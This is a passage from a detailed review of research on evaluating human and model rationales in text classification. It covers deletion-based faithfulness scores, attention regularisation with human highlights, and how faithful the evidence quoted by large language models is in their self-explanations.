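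Another option is to train a new classifier on the fragments, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the retrained classifier is no longer the one that needed explaining. This matters less for judging human highlights, since the aim is to find out whether the words contain enough evidence for *some* classifier. Replacing deleted words with a blank symbol doesn't seem to help much. Kamp and colleagues tried this with four models and got scores similar to those from deletion.

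### Scores that depend on the model

The same explanation can receive different scores from different models even if it is perfectly accurate for each. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models that add up the weights of four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. In both cases, the weights are the correct explanation.

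Comprehensiveness here is the average fall in the model's output as features are deleted one at a time, starting with the most important. The first model's output has fallen by 0.4 after one deletion, 0.7 after two, 0.9 after three and 1.0 after four, so its comprehensiveness is 0.75. The second model's is 0.90, only because that model relies mainly on one feature.

The highest comprehensiveness score an explanation can get also depends on how the model combines evidence. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one has no effect, so even the best explanation scores poorly. Deleting either word has the full effect when the model needs both. In another pair of examples, the highest possible score was 0.6 for a model of the first kind and 0.925 for one of the second. Two real language models had average upper limits of 0.3 and 0.8 on the same dataset.

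Edin and colleagues propose scaling each score between the worst and best that any order of deletion could achieve for that model and text. Carton and colleagues' normalisation corrects only for the classifier's response to an empty input, so it would not remove all of these differences. The normalised scores also kept fluctuating after accuracy had settled when Carton and colleagues tested RoBERTa at successive stages of training. The sufficiency of a set of human highlights therefore depends on the classifier and can change with a little more training.

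### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues showed that deletion scores can easily be raised without changing the explanations. They trained a detector to distinguish full texts, rationales alone, and texts without their rationales. For full texts, the original classifier worked as usual. The system reported complete confidence in the original label when the detector recognised a rationale, and no confidence in that label when it recognised a text without its rationale.

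On the film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 on the full reviews stayed at 92.4. Comprehensiveness for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the trick. The detector recognised the three kinds of input 85% to 94% of the time on these reviews, which confirms that fragments look quite different from ordinary text.

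An honest researcher would not build such a detector, but a network could learn to treat fragments differently without anyone intending it, because many methods train on objectives that resemble the deletion scores. The experiment used rationales from attribution methods and random words, but the trick does not depend on where a rationale comes from, so it should work on human highlights too. A good deletion score for human highlights would then reflect how the system handles fragments, not whether the annotators marked the right words.

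Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a measure designed to catch rationales that encode the label. It uses a separate classifier, trained on texts with random words hidden, to predict the label from the rationale. For each review, they built a rationale from the words most typical, in the training data, of the label that the original classifier had predicted. With ten words per review, the separate classifier was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on full texts. They counted rationales as failing only if accuracy dropped by more than 10%, so these rationales passed.

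This code looks more meaningful than a comma, because words typical of negative reviews are often real complaints. But the selection uses nothing about the original classifier except its final answer, and the code is close to the hidden code that Zheng and colleagues warned about. Such rationales could also overlap well with human highlights.

### Interference from the surrounding words

A sufficiency score depends as much on the words around the rationale as on the quality of the rationale itself. In Kamp and colleagues' version, the score is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label when only the rationale remains, so a higher score means a *less* sufficient rationale.

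In one example, an SST sentence praises a film as one of "the greatest family-oriented" adventures. The classifier's confidence in the positive label is 0.6 for the whole sentence and 0.8 for the quoted words alone, so the score is −0.2. The rest of the sentence lowers the classifier's confidence. Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer to call the measure "contextual impact".

They expected low-scoring highlights to be the most informative, and therefore to accompany correct predictions. In most of their tests, they found either no such pattern or the reverse. After training with highlights, a BERT model that judged whether sentences contained an argument was correct 62 percentage points more often on the highest-scoring tenth of sentences than on the lowest-scoring tenth. The gap was small for two of the four models, and for one of those two it was slightly reversed in one task.

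Part of this pattern comes from the formula itself. Suppose the highlights in two texts each give the classifier a confidence of 0.7 in the correct label. If its confidence in the correct label is 0.9 on the first full text, the score is 0.2. If it mislabels the second full text, with a confidence of only 0.3 in the correct label, the score is −0.4. Texts that the classifier labels correctly will therefore tend to have higher scores even if all the highlights are equally good. This makes the correlation weaker evidence about language but supports the practical conclusion, since two equally good highlights received scores 0.6 apart. A researcher who used such scores to separate good human highlights from bad ones would partly be sorting texts by whether the classifier mislabelled them.

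### Highlights as extra training data

If human highlights contain the important evidence, training a classifier on them should improve it. They did help in Zaidan and colleagues' early experiments, but a fair test has to compare highlighting with other uses of the annotators' time. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* Their classifiers used pathology reports to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in.

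The experiment started with 87,252 reports and added 96,679 human highlights as separate training texts. The highlights averaged about 14 words and came from reports of nearly 600 words. For comparison, the same models were trained with 96,679 additional labelled reports instead of the highlights. The second model in the table has an extra attention mechanism for finding phrases.

| Training data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, phrase model |
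|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports and more reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Adding reports helped both models more than adding highlights did. Filtering the highlights by sufficiency made little difference. The phrase model's macro-F1 was 0.617 with all the highlights, 0.620 without the least sufficient ones, and 0.610 with only those above a high sufficiency threshold. If sufficiency measured how much a highlight helps a model learn, the stricter filter should have worked better.

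Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the goal, but they matched the number of items, not the hours of work. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) considered annotation time and found highlights more efficient than labels for improving performance on unfamiliar data. Metzner and colleagues tested only on reports from the same cancer registries, so both findings may be right.

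### Teaching a classifier where to look

Attention regularisation, the approach behind SRA, keeps the full texts and adds a penalty for departing from the highlights:

*total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss*

*λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an annotator marks only "hate" in "I hate this movie". A plain softmax target puts about 0.48 of the attention on "hate" and about 0.175 on each of the other words. If the classifier gives every word 0.25, the average squared difference from the target is only about 0.017. A penalty this small has little influence when *λ* is also small, so researchers have to tune *λ* for each dataset.

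*ER-Test* covers this method and similar ones that penalise gradient scores instead of attention. Joshi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST and tested them on SST and three other sets of reviews. The table shows accuracy for the versions that penalised the average absolute difference between the scores and the highlight. This penalty worked best overall for sentiment.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
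|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| With highlights, guiding attention | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| With highlights, guiding gradient scores | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |

Highlights did not help on SST, but they did help on unfamiliar reviews and on reviews with small edits that reversed their sentiment. The classifier trained on labels alone classified both the original and the edited review correctly 73.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the classifier trained with highlights guiding its gradient scores.

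These are among the better results from 18 combinations of method and penalty. With one combination, accuracy on Movies fell to 74.7%. Each figure is the average of three training runs. The labels-only classifier's runs varied widely on Movies, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, repeated the experiment with 15 runs per version. Guiding attention raised F1 only from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp, and most of the gain came from having fewer bad runs. When Kamp and colleagues tested four models on 14 tasks, regularisation raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 cases. BERT gained 14% when judging arguments on topics absent from its training data and about 1% on familiar topics, while two of the other models gained nothing in either case.

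### Whether the classifier uses the highlighted words

If a classifier did better on unfamiliar data because it relied on the words humans highlighted, that would support treating the highlights as ground truth. Ferreira and colleagues tested for this reliance with attribution methods not used in training, ALTI and DecompX. Both trace how information passes through all the layers of a network, whereas the usual training penalty affects attention only in the top layer.

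The table shows how well each method's scores matched the SST highlights, measured as the chance that a highlighted token ranks above an unhighlighted one. Random scores would give 50%. The last version requires a close match to the highlights, using a form of attention that combines all the layers.

| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on SST | F1 on Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
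| Labels only | 35.6% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Usual penalty on attention | 78.6% | 64.5% | 57.8% | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Close match required across layers | 63.2% | 87.9% | 81.3% | 91.1 | 89.6 |

The usual penalty greatly changed top-layer attention but hardly changed DecompX's results. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network reduced the penalty by adjusting its last layer, while the layers below continued to use other words. If a classifier outputs its top-layer attention as the rationale, training can therefore make that rationale overlap much more with human highlights without making the classifier rely on the highlighted words.

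When the requirement covered all the layers, the classifier did seem to rely on those words, but it performed worse. The highlights may leave out words the classifier needs, or so strict a requirement may interfere with learning regardless of which words it favours. Requiring an equally close match to random words would help distinguish these explanations, but Ferreira and colleagues didn't try that. Both they and Joshi and colleagues trained on SST, whose highlights come from ratings of phrases, so evidence about words that people marked themselves has to come from other datasets.

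### Random words as a comparison

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary kind of penalty to guide attention either to the human highlight in each text or to the same number of random words, chosen from outside the highlight where possible. They trained BERT and a later model, DeBERTa, on film reviews, SST, HateXplain and texts for or against various topics.

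The regularisation penalty helped most with only 100 or 200 training texts, but it often helped about as much with random words as with human highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty works as noise, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that the model could learn them only by memorising. Models without the penalty soon began to do so, while models with it did not, whether it used human highlights or random words.

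An improvement after training on human highlights therefore doesn't show that people marked the right words. The gains in *ER-Test* might have the same cause, since Joshi and colleagues compared their models with a version that had no penalty, not with one that used random words in place of the highlights.

Human highlights were better than random words when the training data contained a strong misleading pattern. Herrewijnen and colleagues altered the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. A classifier could then predict the label from the punctuation alone.

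With 75% of the reviews altered, BERT trained without a penalty had an F1 of 0.55 on ordinary reviews. Guiding its attention to human highlights raised this to 0.83 with the best penalty, while guiding it to random words raised it only to 0.57. The random words never included the misleading punctuation marks, so directing attention away from the punctuation was not enough by itself. This is the best evidence in these studies that human highlights contain useful information about which words matter.

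But the highlights did not stop BERT from using the punctuation. On reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that it pointed to the wrong label, BERT's F1 was 0.01 with human highlights and 0 without a penalty. Under one penalty, DeBERTa's F1 rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights and to 0.20 with random words. Under another, human and random words gave identical results. Each figure averages three runs.

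Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to identify the words the trained models relied on. Training that brought attention closer to the human highlights did not bring SHAP scores closer to them. On the ordinary datasets, this fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that the penalty changes attention more than it changes the classifier's reasons. But SHAP scores also did not reflect the change in the punctuation experiment, where the models' predictions had clearly improved. A classifier can therefore come to depend less on a misleading pattern without its SHAP rationales matching human highlights any better.

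## Language models that highlight their own evidence

A language model that follows instructions can supply a rationale without special training. The model labels a text, the user asks it to quote the words that support the label, and a program finds those words in the text and marks their tokens. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 part of a review that says a film "could be a blast" and then adds "Alas, these are only hints." The model answered "negative" and, when asked for the most important phrase, quoted the whole second sentence. A list of high-scoring single words could easily have included "blast" without showing that the second sentence reverses the first.

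### From a quote to marked tokens

Problems can start with the model's choice of label. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 labelled more than 80% of their e-SNLI pairs "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). A model that gives one label this often hardly needs the text to choose it, but will still list supporting words when asked.

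The prompt affects how well the words a model highlights match human highlights. Fayyaz and colleagues prompted models with and without the number of words the annotators had marked. Giving the number raised token F1 in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 Turbo on FEVER, F1 rose from 29.5 to 43.2 out of 100. Randl and colleagues likewise asked for as many phrases as the annotators had marked. Specifying the number separates the choice of words from the choice of length, but it gives the model information from the human annotations that no ordinary user could provide.

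Some researchers instead ask the model to score every word. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT rate each word of a film-review sentence from −1 to 1. In one sentence, "entertainment" and "education" got 0.75, "offers" and "rare" got 0.5, and everything else got 0. ChatGPT produced a consistent format only when the prompt requested a list in Python code. The researchers worried that this unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, so they also tried asking for just the most important words, about a fifth of the sentence. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), a study of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, asked several models how they had assigned such scores and got largely inconsistent accounts.

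Words that a model quotes as evidence can be hard to match to tokens in the input, because the same word may occur more than once. One of Fayyaz and colleagues' examples pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with "There are ten children playing". The annotators marked "five" and "ten", which contradict each other. Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing", which occur in both sentences, so a program cannot tell which occurrences it meant. Randl and colleagues marked the first occurrence. In a review that contains "a good cast" and later "not a good film", that rule would put a quoted "good" in the wrong phrase. Asking the model for phrases helps, since "not a good film" occurs only once.

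The model may also quote words that are not in the text, because it has corrected a spelling, joined two distant phrases or substituted a synonym. Suppose an annotator marked four words and the model lists five. Two of the five match the annotator's, and one is not in the text. If the scoring program drops the missing word, token F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 4), or 0.50. If it counts the word as an error, F1 is 0.44.

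*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) uses exact and approximate matching to extract quotes from explanations of hate speech labels. It then masks the quotes and measures the change in the model's estimated probability that the post is hateful. An explanation scores 0 if it quotes nothing or the entire post. But for a post that the model labels not hateful, the score is 1 minus the change, so quoting only "the" would score close to 1 because masking it barely changes the probability.

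### Reasons requested after the answer

A language model usually labels the text first and is then asked to quote its evidence. It generates the quote from the text, the label and what it learned in training about the words people cite for such labels. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the quote reflects the computation that produced the label, so the quote can be plausible without being faithful.

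Fayyaz and colleagues' experiment happens to show how loosely a model's highlights can be connected to its own prediction. Human highlights explain the correct label, so to compare models with people, the researchers asked each model to explain that label, whatever it would have predicted itself. The models still highlighted words, even though in many cases they would not have chosen that label.

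Huang and colleagues also tried putting the explanation before the label. The listed words are then in the model's context when it writes the label, so they can influence which label it chooses. But the full text is there too, and the model can ignore its own list, much as the label head in Bhat and colleagues' model can ignore the marked tokens.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes using self-consistency checks to test the evidence a model quotes. If a model lists certain words as important, it should not be able to reach the same label without them. The check needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. It is too strict for repetitive texts, because a model that correctly cites "dreadful" can still get the label from "I wanted my money back" elsewhere in the text.

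### Four open models on three tasks

Brandl and Eberle's comparison, first posted in 2024 and revised in May 2026, tests whether the passages language models quote as evidence resemble human rationales. They used four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models labelled the sentiment of SST sentences in English, Danish and Italian, checked RaFoLa's news articles for signs of forced labour, and checked Climate-Fever's claims against Wikipedia passages.

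Agreement with human annotators varied widely by task. Brandl and Eberle measured it with kappa because kappa corrects for chance. Scores were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on SST, between 0.12 and 0.48 on RaFoLa, and between 0.12 and 0.24 on Climate-Fever. The drop from SST to RaFoLa could come from length alone, since RaFoLa's articles offer far more words to choose from than SST's sentences. Length is a poor explanation for the low scores on Climate-Fever, where the passages are short. There the relevant words depend on the claim, so a model has to work out how the passage relates to the claim before it can quote anything useful. Climate-Fever's human annotators also averaged only 0.36 with each other, which makes the models' scores look less bad.

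The results for Danish and Italian may not carry over to languages with fewer resources. *X-MuTeST* (2026) gives the example of a hostile Hindi comment saying that dogs are allowed to bark. GPT-3.5 picked out the word for dogs, an explicit insult that is easy to find, but missed two other terms that people had marked. The paper attributes the gap to social and cultural aspects of language that such models often overlook, though this is a single example from an old model.

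### What the masking test favoured

Brandl and Eberle also masked tokens to test whether the quoted words affected the model's output. By this test, self-explanations were at least as faithful as human rationales. The attribution methods often highlighted formatting tokens, which organise the prompt but contain no opinions or facts.

High scores for formatting tokens may be accurate, since a model may depend on formatting to process a prompt. Randl and colleagues make a similar point about punctuation, which matters for understanding language but not necessarily for the task. But these tokens don't help explain why one review got a negative label and another a positive one, because both prompts contain the same formatting. Ranking only the review's tokens would allow a fairer comparison with quotes, which come from the review by design.

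When a test masks tokens one at a time, the order of masking also affects the result. An attribution method ranks its tokens, but a quote or a human highlight is an unordered set, so the test needs another way to order its tokens. Brandl and Eberle used a greedy search, which at each step chooses the token with the largest effect on the model.

Suppose the rationale is "a dreadful film", and that masking "dreadful" lowers the model's confidence by 0.40, "film" by a further 0.05 and "a" by nothing. The greedy order gives total falls of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45, an average of 0.43. Masking the same words from left to right gives 0, 0.40 and 0.45, an average of 0.28. The rationale hasn't changed, but the greedy search has consulted the model about which word to mask first. It therefore favours the rationales it is applied to over rankings that an attribution method fixed in advance. The comparison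 between self-explanations and human rationales suffers less from this, provided both get the same treatment. (Masked texts are also unlike ordinary ones, which affects every test of this kind.)

A more serious limitation is that, for sentiment and forced labour, Brandl and Eberle asked for a rationale only when the model's label was correct. This suits the comparison with people, whose highlights explain the correct label, but a model's rationale matters most for the texts it misreads. If a model had called the Jodie Foster review positive, they wouldn't have asked it for a rationale. We therefore can't know from the study whether it would have quoted "lavish" and "luscious", which would help to explain the error, or "emotional wasteland", which would hide it.

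The filter also means that each model is scored on a different set of reviews. If one model labels 95 of 100 reviews correctly and another labels 70, at least 25 reviews count towards the first model's kappa but not the second's. Those reviews are probably harder than average, so the weaker model is scored on easier texts.

### Studies that reached other conclusions

Fayyaz and colleagues kept the misclassified texts, and their results were much less favourable to self-explanations. They compared the words that models quoted as evidence with the words picked by three attribution methods. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of about 100 short biographies where the task is to identify a medical occupation. Three of their models were open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3), tested before and after fine-tuning on the labels. The table gives token F1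 with human highlights, averaged over these three models, for lists of words of the same length as the highlights. "Gradient" is the simplest of the gradient methods.

| Dataset | Quotes, before | Gradient, before | Quotes, after | Gradient, after | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 42.9 | 40.9 | 36.6 | 47.0 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 25.3 | 34.3 | 26.5 | 38.2 | 33.9 |
| MedicalBios | 51.3 | 39.0 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 22.0 |

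The study concludes that attribution methods usually match human annotations better than the model's own quotes do, especially after fine-tuning. The averages only partly support this. Before fine-tuning, the quotes matched better on two of the three datasets, and on MedicalBios they still did afterwards. On FEVER, the quotes did worse than random words, possibly because the human highlights there include words such as "on", which a model is unlikely to list as important but a random selection will often include.

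GPT-4 Turbo's quotes scored 52.5, 43.2 and 60.8 on the three datasets, higher than every other score in the corresponding rows. The researchers could not compute attribution scores for GPT-4 Turbo because they had no access to its internals, so these results don't show that quotes beat attribution within the same model. They do suggest that the other quotes were weak partly because small models produced them.

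The results on faithfulness are clearer. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed. More changes mean a more faithful rationale. Before fine-tuning, the test barely worked on e-SNLI and FEVER. Masking *every* word changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral and Llama 2, because these models strongly favoured one label. The researchers suspect that this problem also explains why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks. This table shows the percentage of labels that masking changed after fine-tuning, again averaged over the three models.

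| Dataset | Quotes | Gradient | Human highlight | Random words | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 23.9 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 27.3 | 69.1 |
| FEVER | 9.0 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 24.0 |
| MedicalBios | 13.0 | 16.0 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 76.9 |

For every model on every dataset, masking the human highlights changed more labels than masking the words the model quoted, whereas Brandl and Eberle found quotes to be at least as faithful as human highlights. On e-SNLI, masking the quotes changed slightly fewer labels than masking random words. Misquoting may explain some of this. A random draw always supplies the full number of words to mask, but when a model lists too few words, or words that aren't in the text, less of the text gets masked.

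Fine-tuning may also have put the quotes at a disadvantage. It trained the models to give labels, not to quote evidence, and Llama 3's F1 on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0. MedicalBios is the only dataset on which all three models were accurate before fine-tuning, so it allows a comparison without the effects of fine-tuning. For the untuned Mistral and Llama 2, masking the quotes changed fewer labels than masking the gradient method's words (19% against 30% for Mistral, 21% against 37% for Llama 2). For Llama 3, the most recent of the three, masking the quotes changed 37% of the labels, against 29% for the best attribution method. Attribution therefore didn't outperform quoting in every case in this study, though the small number of biographies makes the Llama 3 result weak evidence.

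On SST sentences, Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's self-explanations were about as faithful as LIME and occlusion, which deletes one word at a time, although the methods picked quite different words. The similar results may be due to the test, because ChatGPT had to state its own confidence as a number, and the numbers were too coarse to reflect small changes. If a model reports 0.9 for a sentence and still reports 0.9 after any single word is deleted, occlusion gives every word a score of 0, and no explanation can do better than another. Huang and colleagues suspect that the usual tests don't suit such models, and note that people couldn't quantify the effect of deleting one word from a long sentence either. Randl and colleagues add that the sample was small, at 100 sentences.

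A 2024 experiment tested three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 200 food recall notices and 200 film review snippets. The models' self-explanations, which quoted words from the text, correlated with human highlights on both tasks, though on the reviews some quotes matched exactly and others not at all. The self-explanations correlated with attribution scores only on the food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually decide the label. Attribution did no better than self-explanation in the masking test.

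Human highlights also did well in that test, and Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they imitate human judgement. If so, a quote is reliable when the model relies on the words a person would cite, but misleading when the model relies on anything else, such as a spurious correlation. This might partly explain why the studies conflict. In sentiment analysis, the words people cite are mostly the words a good model needs, but in e-SNLI a model can often guess the label from habits of phrasing that nobody would highlight.

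In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three tasks and models with up to 70 billion parameters. They conclude that the quotes are largely plausible but do not fully reflect the model's decision process, and call the quotes the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

Part of the case against the quotes in the 2024 experiment was that they correlated weakly with attention and gradient scores. That evidence is only as good as the scores, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that Integrated Gradients and attention were of little use for telling which parts of its context a model had used. The low correlation could therefore be due to unfaithful quotes or unreliable scores. The same doubt applies to *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language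 Models* (2025), which trains models on self-explanations built around the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. Such training can make the quotes only about as faithful as the ranking.

### Larger and newer models

Brandl and Eberle's finding about formatting tokens comes only from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. So do their conclusions, and those of Fayyaz and colleagues, about how faithful quotes are. Work from 2026 on larger models mostly tests something other than quotes.

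Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit a text as little as possible so that their own label for it would change. The models had from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and the texts were ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, and more of the larger models' edits fell inside the human highlights.

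In one version of the prompt, the model had to identify the main evidence for its label and then edit those words. The edits matched the human highlights better but changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that asking for a rationale makes explanations resemble human ones more closely without making them more faithful. However, the edits were also smaller, which may partly explain why they changed the label less often.

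Researchers can easily check an edit by feeding the new text back to the model, so Randl and colleagues prefer edits to quotes. They suggest generating several edits and keeping those that change the prediction. But a successful edit can be larger than necessary, and then it reveals little about which words mattered. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which used tables of data instead of texts, found that models either changed far more than necessary or made small changes that failed to alter the prediction.

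The closest recent evidence on quotes comes from Hu and Lee, who compared GPT-4o, now an old model, with six open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. On two datasets of explicit hate speech, GPT-4o's quotes strongly affected its predictions, while Mistral and the smallest model often quoted irrelevant passages.

Larger models seem to give more faithful free-text explanations, up to a point. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that faithfulness rose with size within each model family, up to 72 billion parameters. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found no clear trend among commercial models and suggests that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. If the same holds for quotes, results from the smallest models are the least likely to carry over.

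Compressing a model can make its explanations less faithful. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. On e-SNLI, quantisation lowered the average faithfulness of the word-importance explanations that models gave on request, and no quantisation method was consistently better at preserving it.
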